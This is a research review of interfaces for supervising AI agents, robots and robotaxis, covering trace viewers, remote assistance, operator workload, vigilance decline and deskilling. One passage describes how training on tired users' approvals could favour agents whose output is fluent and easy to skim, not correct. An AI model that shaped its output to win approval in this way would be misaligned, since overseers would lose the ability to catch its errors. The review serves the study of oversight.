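| Study | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (VibeTrace) | 20 | Answered questions about what happened in a run, where it failed and why | 95% correct, against 76% with ordinary logs; 44 seconds per question, against 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues (AgentGUI) | 8 | Looked up facts about a run | 93% correct, against 80%; 90 seconds per question, against 145 |
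| *Graphectory Viewer* | 5 | Found runs with given features, such as a command repeated 20 times | Preliminary evidence of better performance |
| Suh and colleagues (Atlas) | 14 | Reviewed research runs and rated the tool | Higher ratings for understanding decisions; lower workload |
| Sajadi and colleagues (TraceView) | 5 | Tried the tool and gave opinions | Rated easier to scan than raw logs |

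Only VibeTrace's test included finding errors, and its questions told people what to look for. That is a fair test of how well developers diagnose a problem they have already noticed, but it does not show whether people would notice one that nobody had pointed out, as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had to. The red symbols would not help with the aquarium either, since an agent can guess a price without any action failing. The AgentGUI result is also weaker than it looks, because a single score of 50% lowered the older interface's average.

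*Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) describes a tool that spares people most of the work of reading traces. The tool has an AI model judge each step and each complete run, then groups the criticisms into recurring faults. A developer might learn that one component often ignores all but the first page of search results, which would be hard to discover by reading one trace at a time. The researchers compared the tool's findings with errors that people had labelled, but did not test it with users.

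The tool also writes a list of requirements for each task and checks whether the agent met them, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did by hand. With GPT-5 as the judge, the share of requirements met predicted success with an AUC between 0.52, which is hardly better than chance, and 0.83, depending on the agent and the task. A single overall score for the run usually predicted success better.

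The lists did especially badly on customer-service tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse the request. The tool had access only to the customer's request, so its requirements counted fulfilling that request as success. If an airline customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids, such a list could show a green tick beside "refund issued".

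## Interfaces for robots, vehicles and fleets

A person checking a software agent's work can usually open the file or web page that the agent used. A person supervising a distant robot has to judge the scene through the robot's sensors, and the scene keeps changing while they look. A mistake can also cause physical damage, which can't be undone by restoring a saved copy.

### What a remote operator loses

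Teleoperation means driving a machine from a distance. For example, an operator might use a tracked robot to close a valve in a damaged plant. Someone standing beside the valve could see the whole room by turning their head, but the operator sees only what is in front of the camera. The back of the robot may therefore hit a pipe that left the camera's view a few seconds ago. A wider lens shows more of the room but makes objects look smaller and farther away.

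Depth is also hard to judge from a single camera. A gripper touching the valve can look much like one ten centimetres in front of it. The operator doesn't feel the robot tilt or its tracks slip. A camera fixed to the robot tilts with it, so a dangerous slope may look almost level.

Delay makes all of this worse. *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots* (Chen, Haas and Barnes, 2007) describes how operators switch to making a small movement, waiting to see the result, and then moving again when the delay exceeds about a second.

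Much shorter delays matter at driving speeds. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between the company's driverless taxis and its American support centres, and 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. If someone drove one of these cars remotely at 30 mph, the video would take that long to reach them, and their command would probably take about as long to get back. Between filming a hazard and responding to the command, the car would travel about 4 metres with a driver in the US and nearly 7 metres with one abroad, not counting the driver's reaction time.

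### Maps, outside views and planned paths

If the camera video and the map are in separate panels, the operator has to work out which doorway on the map matches the one in the video. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, put the video inside a 3D map, positioned and angled to match where the camera was pointing. Walls stay on the map after they leave the camera's view, which partly makes up for how narrow that view is.

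Software can also draw the robot from behind and above, as many racing games do. This outside-in view shows how much room the robot has on each side and whether it is tilting. But the drawing contains only what the sensors have detected. If a laser scanner misses a glass door, the drawing shows an open passage, so the camera picture should stay on the screen too.

The software can compensate for delay by drawing a "ghost" of the robot where it should be when the next command arrives. The operator then steers the ghost. This works less well in mud, where the tracks may slip and leave the real robot behind the ghost.

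People working beside a robot have a different problem, because they can see it but may not know where it will go next. An augmented-reality headset can draw the robot's planned path over the real scene, which presents the predictions in Chen's third level of transparency as a picture. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, with people who shared a workspace with a flying robot. They compared four designs with a baseline in which people could judge only from the robot's orientation:

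- a line through the robot's next destinations
- an arrow that moved along the path ahead of the robot
- a large eye that looked where the robot was about to go
- a small radar-like map showing where the robot was

Several of the designs made people significantly more efficient at their task, though greater efficiency doesn't mean people were better at catching a bad plan. None of the designs was best on every measure.

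Rosen, Whitney and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Communicating and Controlling Robot Arm Motion Intent through Mixed-Reality Head-Mounted Displays* (2019). They asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm's planned movement would hit blocks on a table. People were faster and about 15% more accurate when they saw the movement drawn over the real arm than when they used the next best display. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about explanations, because people could check the plan directly against the blocks. But if the drawing is out of line with the room by a few centimetres, a movement that would hit a block may appear to miss it.

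### Touch feedback for vehicle monitoring

Operators watching several camera feeds may find a warning easier to feel than to see. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested this with 18 people who monitored a simulated car and drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones approached at 15 metres per second.

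Participants had four camera views, a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from, or both. For the car, vibrations on the back of the vest indicated eight possible positions. The drone had 14, at three heights, so vibrations on the chest or abdomen showed whether a hazard was above or below. After each trial, participants rated their awareness with SART and their workload with NASA-TLX:

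| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Awareness ratings were significantly higher with the vest, with or without the cameras. Compared with cameras alone, only the vest and cameras together significantly improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation. Workload did not differ significantly between displays. People rated the drone as harder to monitor.

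SART relies on self-ratings, which is a particular problem for the vest-only trials because the screens were off and participants could not see a hazard they had missed. Participants also reported the number of hazards, where they came from and in what order, but Wang and colleagues don't say how accurate those reports were.

The simulator also gave the vest accurate positions for every vehicle. A real detector will miss some hazards, and an operator with only a vest would get no warning of them. The case for adding vibration to a camera display therefore seems stronger than the case for replacing the cameras, even though overall awareness did not differ significantly between the two versions with the vest.

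### Reviewing a mission afterwards

An operator can also learn how a robot behaves by reviewing a completed mission. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated ground vehicles while counting objects in photographs. The vehicles drove themselves, slowed for some hazards, and stopped and asked for help at others. They also flagged objects, sometimes wrongly, and the participants had to correct the mistakes.

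After the first mission, one group saw a replay in a "virtual spectator" interface. The interface outlined a vehicle in green when it was driving itself, orange when it was slowing down, red when it had stopped, and cyan when the participant had taken over. It also coloured the hazards and showed what the participant had done with the controls. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only heard a description. Everyone then did another mission.

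The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT questions, pausing each mission five times. Average improvements were similar across the groups:

| Review | Task performance | Awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual spectator | +24% | +19% |
| Screen recording | +16% | +10% |
| Description only | +20% | +20% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 28 people who started with below-average awareness, scores rose by 72% with the virtual spectator, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description. The overall difference in this subgroup was not significant either (p = 0.10), although the abstract presents the result as a benefit of the new interface. Every group had some kind of review, so the general improvement may have come from practice.

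### How many machines one person can supervise

Robots save labour when one person can look after several of them. A common estimate of how many, which Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003, is called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. If a warehouse robot can run for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out, or the number of robots one operator can handle, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep working, and by the time the operator has helped all ten, the first needs help again.

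This works only if the robots take turns perfectly. In practice, two may ask for help in the same minute and then none for three minutes. The operator can't use the quiet time to answer requests that haven't arrived yet, so a queue forms.

The table shows the average time a robot waits before the operator turns to it, using a standard queueing model in which working and helping times vary randomly around their averages. After switching to another robot, the operator also needs time to work out where it is and what it was doing, so the last column adds 30 seconds to each interaction.

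| Robots | Average wait if helping takes 1 minute | Average wait with 30 seconds to regain awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 7 | 1.0 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 10 | 2.0 minutes | 5.2 minutes |

With ten robots, the extra half minute more than doubles the wait. So a display that saves the operator 20 seconds at each switch, for example by replaying the moments before the robot stopped, could be more useful than it seems.

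In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found that including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Lost situation awareness caused most of the delay. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

Better automation may not help as much as the formula suggests. Suppose an upgrade lets each robot run for 18 minutes instead of 9, but the remaining requests are harder and the operator knows less about what the robot has been doing. If each request now takes 2 minutes, the fan-out is still 10.

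The worst case is a problem that affects every robot at once. If the warehouse's wireless network fails and all ten robots ask for help, they wait an average of 4.5 minutes, and the last one waits 9, even if the operator needs no time to regain awareness. A company that staffs for average demand will have too few operators on such a day. How much that matters depends on the machine, since a warehouse robot can usually stand still safely but a drone may run out of battery.

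### What robotaxi assistants see and decide

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of these ideas. By February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Agents answer questions from any car instead of watching particular ones. When a car's software has low confidence about something, it sends a question to an available agent.

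According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D drawing of what the car perceives around it. This combination is sensible for someone who has just joined the scene, because rewinding shows what led up to the request, and comparing the drawing with the video may reveal something the car has missed.

Most communication between the car and the agent consists of questions and answers. At a construction site, for example, the car might send a query about which lane the traffic cones are meant to close. The agent can also mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. After one of Waymo's cars hit a child in Santa Monica, an agent phoned the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

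Advising a vehicle in this way differs from driving it. An adviser suggests something, and the vehicle's software decides whether and how to do it. A remote driver operates the steering, brakes and accelerator, so a delayed picture can directly cause a crash. Seven companies described their arrangements to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The truck company Aurora's reply, by Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, draws this line most firmly, while Tesla's allows some driving:

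| Company | What remote staff can do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information and advice | No remote driving |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | The car carries it out only if it judges it safe |
| Waymo | Answer questions and propose paths; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to leave a lane on a fast road | 2 mph for a short distance; used only in training so far |
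| Tesla | Give advice, change the route, nudge the car forwards or back; drive it as a last resort | Can take control only at 2 mph or less, then drive at up to 10 mph |

Delay does less harm at low speed. At 10 mph, a car covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, about a third of the distance at 30 mph. Tesla argues that brief remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. This is an advantage over a system that can only advise, because a car that rejects every suggestion will stay where it is.

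A vehicle can also need help from someone at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer in Austin who had to move a Waymo car. After getting into the front seat, the officer, who was in contact with Waymo, took nearly a minute to turn off the automated driving and drive the car into a garage. A police officer may never have used these controls, so the controls need to be much simpler than a remote agent's.

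### When advice is wrong

The companies emphasise that the car can reject bad advice. Waymo's letter describes a car that waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car's sensors could detect the cyclist, so it did not depend on the agent noticing. But this protection is much weaker when the car requests information that it can't determine itself.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the agent replied "No". The agent was only advising, but the wrong answer set the car moving again, and it passed the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

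A wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" makes the passengers wait a little longer. To make a wrong "no" less likely, the screen could show a close-up of the stop arm and replay several seconds of the bus's lights, since a flashing light can look dark at any one moment. Waymo could also require a second agent to confirm a "no" independently. That would catch some errors, but it would take up agents' time, which is a problem when many cars are waiting.

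### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but their requests came so close together that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

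The staffing figures from February show how quickly a fleet can get into this position. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. With 43 cars per agent, the agents can keep up as long as each car sends a request less than about once every 21 minutes. If every car instead sent a new request five minutes after its last answer, it would wait about 16 minutes for the next answer. The 30-second figure is invented, and the example overstates the effect of a power cut in one city, because agents serve the whole fleet. Still, staffing that is more than sufficient on an ordinary day can be far too low when one event affects many cars.

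Accounts of the harm differ in emphasis. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told California regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". In comments filed by San Francisco, the city's emergency agencies reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, and long waits for emergency dispatchers. The agencies acknowledged that their records could not give a full picture.

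Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it was now giving the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it removes a human check from some junctions.

Horvitz's rule for when software should ask helps explain the problem. Asking always took 15 seconds in the coding agent example, but in a fleet each request also delays every car behind it in the queue, so the total delay from asking rises as the queue grows. If a car's software estimates that a junction is almost certainly clear, it might be reasonable for the car to ask on a quiet day but not when 200 others are waiting.

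The agents' display could also help by grouping requests by place and type. One cause had produced many separate messages, as in an alarm flood, and grouping them would show a supervisor that hundreds of cars had sent requests about dark traffic lights in one city. The supervisor could then send all of them the same information, or stop new trips before the queue grew. A control for answering many cars at once would need safeguards, because one wrong answer would affect hundreds of them.

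### What regulators want, and errors nobody asks about

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, who had studied waiting times for drone operators, saw the power cut as a reason to regulate remote assistance. Senator Markey's office argued in its report on the seven companies that a car with nobody behind the wheel needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. But the public lacks some of the figures needed to judge those safeguards. Waymo told the senator that the rate of help requests from its cars and its policy on the number of vehicles per agent were confidential.

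Those figures would not cover mistakes that the car doesn't recognise. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, but it still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. By the company's figures, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

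A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane won't request help with it. Waymo's agents respond only to requests, so a better screen or a shorter queue would not alert them to the mistake. Agents might catch some of these errors by watching every car, but each agent would have 43 cars to watch. A separate check could compare each car's route with reported road closures and alert an agent to any conflict, even without a request from the car, but it would miss unreported closures.

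## Attention, skill and job quality over long periods

A remote agent assigned to watch 43 driverless taxis would see correct driving nearly all the time. Few people can keep looking for mistakes when they rarely see any, and the effects build up over hours, months and years. Most interface experiments last an hour or two, which is too short to measure much of this buildup.

### Long watches and reliable automation

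During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines missed more of them the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a pointer that moved round a blank dial one small step per second and occasionally made a double step. People watched for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double step. In 1948, he reported that they missed about 15% of them in the first half hour and roughly a quarter or more in each later half hour. Most of the decline came early, which fits Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching.

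Operators can miss more automation failures when they have other work to do and the automation's reliability stays constant. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the software failed to respond, and the person had to notice. People noticed about a third of these failures when the software's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, even with constant reliability.

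People could see the failures, but they paid less attention to the gauges when the software seemed steady and other tasks were waiting. This is a fairly sensible way to divide attention, so it is hard to change through training. Anthropic's testers may have been doing the same when they stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. A visible failure can make people more careful, but among the 36 programmers supervising a coding agent, the extra care seemed to fade after one correct task.

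### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the image stays on the screen until they have finished with it, as an X-ray does. Mackworth's double steps, by contrast, were gone in a second. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people looked for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Targets are even rarer in breast screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

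Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (g = 1.80 for the change in criterion), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') did not change significantly. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects.

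The dispatcher who caught 80% of bad proposals and rejected 10% of good ones had a criterion of 0.22. If bad proposals become rare and the criterion rises to 0.9 while d' stays the same, the dispatcher will catch only 56% of bad proposals but reject only 2.5% of good ones. Among 1,000 proposals, ten of them bad, the total number of mistakes will fall from about 101 to 29, but the dispatcher will accept about four, rather than two, of the bad proposals that the railway needs someone to catch.

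People also search less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Over months, operators might also lose the ability to do the work unaided. The best-known evidence is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date.

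The researchers compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was not a randomised comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were busier and may have seen different kinds of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could greatly affect what they found. The two centres with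 the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those rates had been high partly by chance.

Even with the AI software on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. This could mean that the software only partly made up for a loss of skill or attention. But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen with or without the software.

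A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The table shows the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
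| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. A modest loss is still possible, since the interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not helped those doctors, so they may never have depended on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' detection fell because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once the AI is gone. I find that more plausible than a loss of skill, because the doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have been searching less carefully. This matters for training, because practice restores a lost skill but may not make doctors search more carefully.

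### Planted cases and feedback

Airports already use software called threat image projection to make rare targets appear more often. It adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, then reveals that the item was fictitious when the screener spots it. Managers use the results to decide who needs more training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted cases also improve detection of real targets. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary trials, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted trials, each with a T and followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without noticeably increasing false alarms.

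But planted cases helped only with targets like the planted ones. When students had to look for both T and O and every planted target was a T, they found no more Os than before. Eye tracking in a later experiment may explain why: students looked first at shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in planted trials, and did not inspect more of the screen. A railway that planted only wrong speed limits might therefore teach dispatchers to check speeds without making them any better at checking platform lengths.

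Planted cases also take time. Those 50 trials added a fifth to the students' work and raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. If one real case in 1,000 contained a target, reaching 25% would take 332 planted cases for every 1,000 real ones. A much smaller number might help, but the experiment doesn't show how small. In breast screening, a second reader may be a better use of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

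The evidence on feedback is mixed. Mackworth found that telling watchers whether they had caught or missed each signal largely prevented the decline. But in the studies pooled by Caruso and colleagues, feedback after every trial made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that no target had been present. An interface could instead give feedback only on planted cases and known misses. Feedback on real cases also requires someone to establish the right answer, which is easy when staff can open a bag but slow for a medical scan.

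### Alternating tasks and limiting sessions

Giving people some of the work to do by hand could keep them attentive and skilled. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people noticed more automation failures after briefly doing the automated task themselves. But the benefit may be limited. Doctors at the Polish centres already alternated between days with and without AI, so if the fall in detection was real, alternation did not prevent it.

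At the rates in the Norwegian trial, if inexperienced doctors switched the AI off one day in five to work unaided, they would find polyps in about 1.5 fewer patients per 100. Practising on a simulator avoids this loss, but someone has to pay for the simulator and the doctors' time away from patients.

Good evidence supports shorter sessions for watching tasks. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their initial performance. EU aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Keeping two screens staffed on that schedule takes three people, although they can do other work during their breaks from viewing.

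An operator who takes over a refinery or a half-finished software project needs time to learn what is going on, so changing operators often could do more harm than good.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

Oversight can also be a bad job. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The 159 students had 2,493 conversations with it, far more than anyone could have watched live.

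The tutors had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but found the reviews repetitive. They didn't know whether their comments changed anything, and felt cut off from the students. One said the problem was not that the task took time but that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | How it went |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Made the work more interesting, though still repetitive |
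| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Inbox with comments on the tutors' reviews | Welcome, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| Messages to students | Made some interventions more direct, but students couldn't reply |
| Saving conversations for later | Little needed, though one tutor used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| One revision of the assistant based on the tutors' comments | Made the purpose clearer, but not the effect of later comments |

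The filter and the sharing page helped most. But the filter could weaken oversight if tutors choose interesting conversations and the assistant makes its mistakes in dull ones. Assigning some conversations at random would reduce that risk.

The tutors' comments usually had no effect, so the interface had none to show them. The lecturer had decided not to feed the comments into the assistant continuously until their quality was clear. This was a reasonable precaution, but it left the tutors writing comments week after week without seeing results. Connection with students also remained a problem.

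Tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, such as how much help to give. One tutor noticed that they had criticised it for something in one chat and for the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but somebody with authority has to settle them. Until then, nobody can calculate a hit rate, because there is no agreed definition of an error.

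Eight tutors used the new features for about three weeks, and the study did not measure whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes. Their questionnaire answers also partly contradict what they said. They praised the new contact with colleagues, yet all but one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. Perhaps a little contact made them notice how little they had.

### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

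In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current software agents damage the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while checking a long, fast stream of plans, tool calls and explanations. They tire of approving things and start to skim. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, they also lose the knowledge they need to spot errors, and beginners may never acquire it.

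Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could unintentionally get worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such output, making careful checking even less likely.

Their proposals go well beyond the screen:

- Before seeing the agent's recommendation, users record their own.
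- Agents group related actions for review, and software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Employers plant known errors, and give an overseer who misses them a break, different work or more training.
- Overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, take enforced breaks and share long tasks.
- The person who approves an agent's work does not benefit from its approval, and has no target for the volume of output.

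Only the last proposal addresses incentives. A programmer whose manager counts finished features has a reason to approve quickly, however good the interface is. Tracking how long people spend on reviews or how often they object could reveal fading attention, but it is also workplace surveillance. Employees who know that quick approvals look bad can also wait before clicking.

This position paper does not test its proposals as a package. Its account of fatigue is well supported, but there is less evidence that using agents causes a lasting loss of skill. The paper anticipates the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a longer plan is running. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn better ways of supervising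 agents. The feedback loop is also still a hypothesis, which developers could test by comparing approvals with how many planted errors the same users catch.

### Fewer, larger decisions

Experiments since Mackworth's have shown that people are poor at watching for rare events, so perhaps they should not do this kind of watching at all. It may be better to ask them for a few decisions that need their knowledge, such as what an agent may access or change, which plan it should follow and whether the result is acceptable. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than permission prompts, which may mean that they engaged more with plans. Two of Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals, limits set in advance and review in batches, are consistent with this approach.

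Faas and colleagues use the term "anticipatory oversight" for setting limits beforehand. They expect it to be more varied than monitoring or reading logs, but note that nobody has yet studied it empirically. It would also let one person oversee far more activity, since a single rule can cover thousands of actions.

This arrangement seems better for most software agents, provided that something else monitors the agent and can stop it in time. Like approving a plan, it works less well when the important facts emerge only during the task. A mistake in a rule also affects every case the rule covers. People still need practice in the underlying work to make large decisions well.

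Oversight is also harder to measure when people make fewer decisions. If one item in ten were a test with a planted error, a reviewer who checks 200 prompts a week would see 20 planted errors in a week, while one who approves four plans a week would need about a year to see as many.
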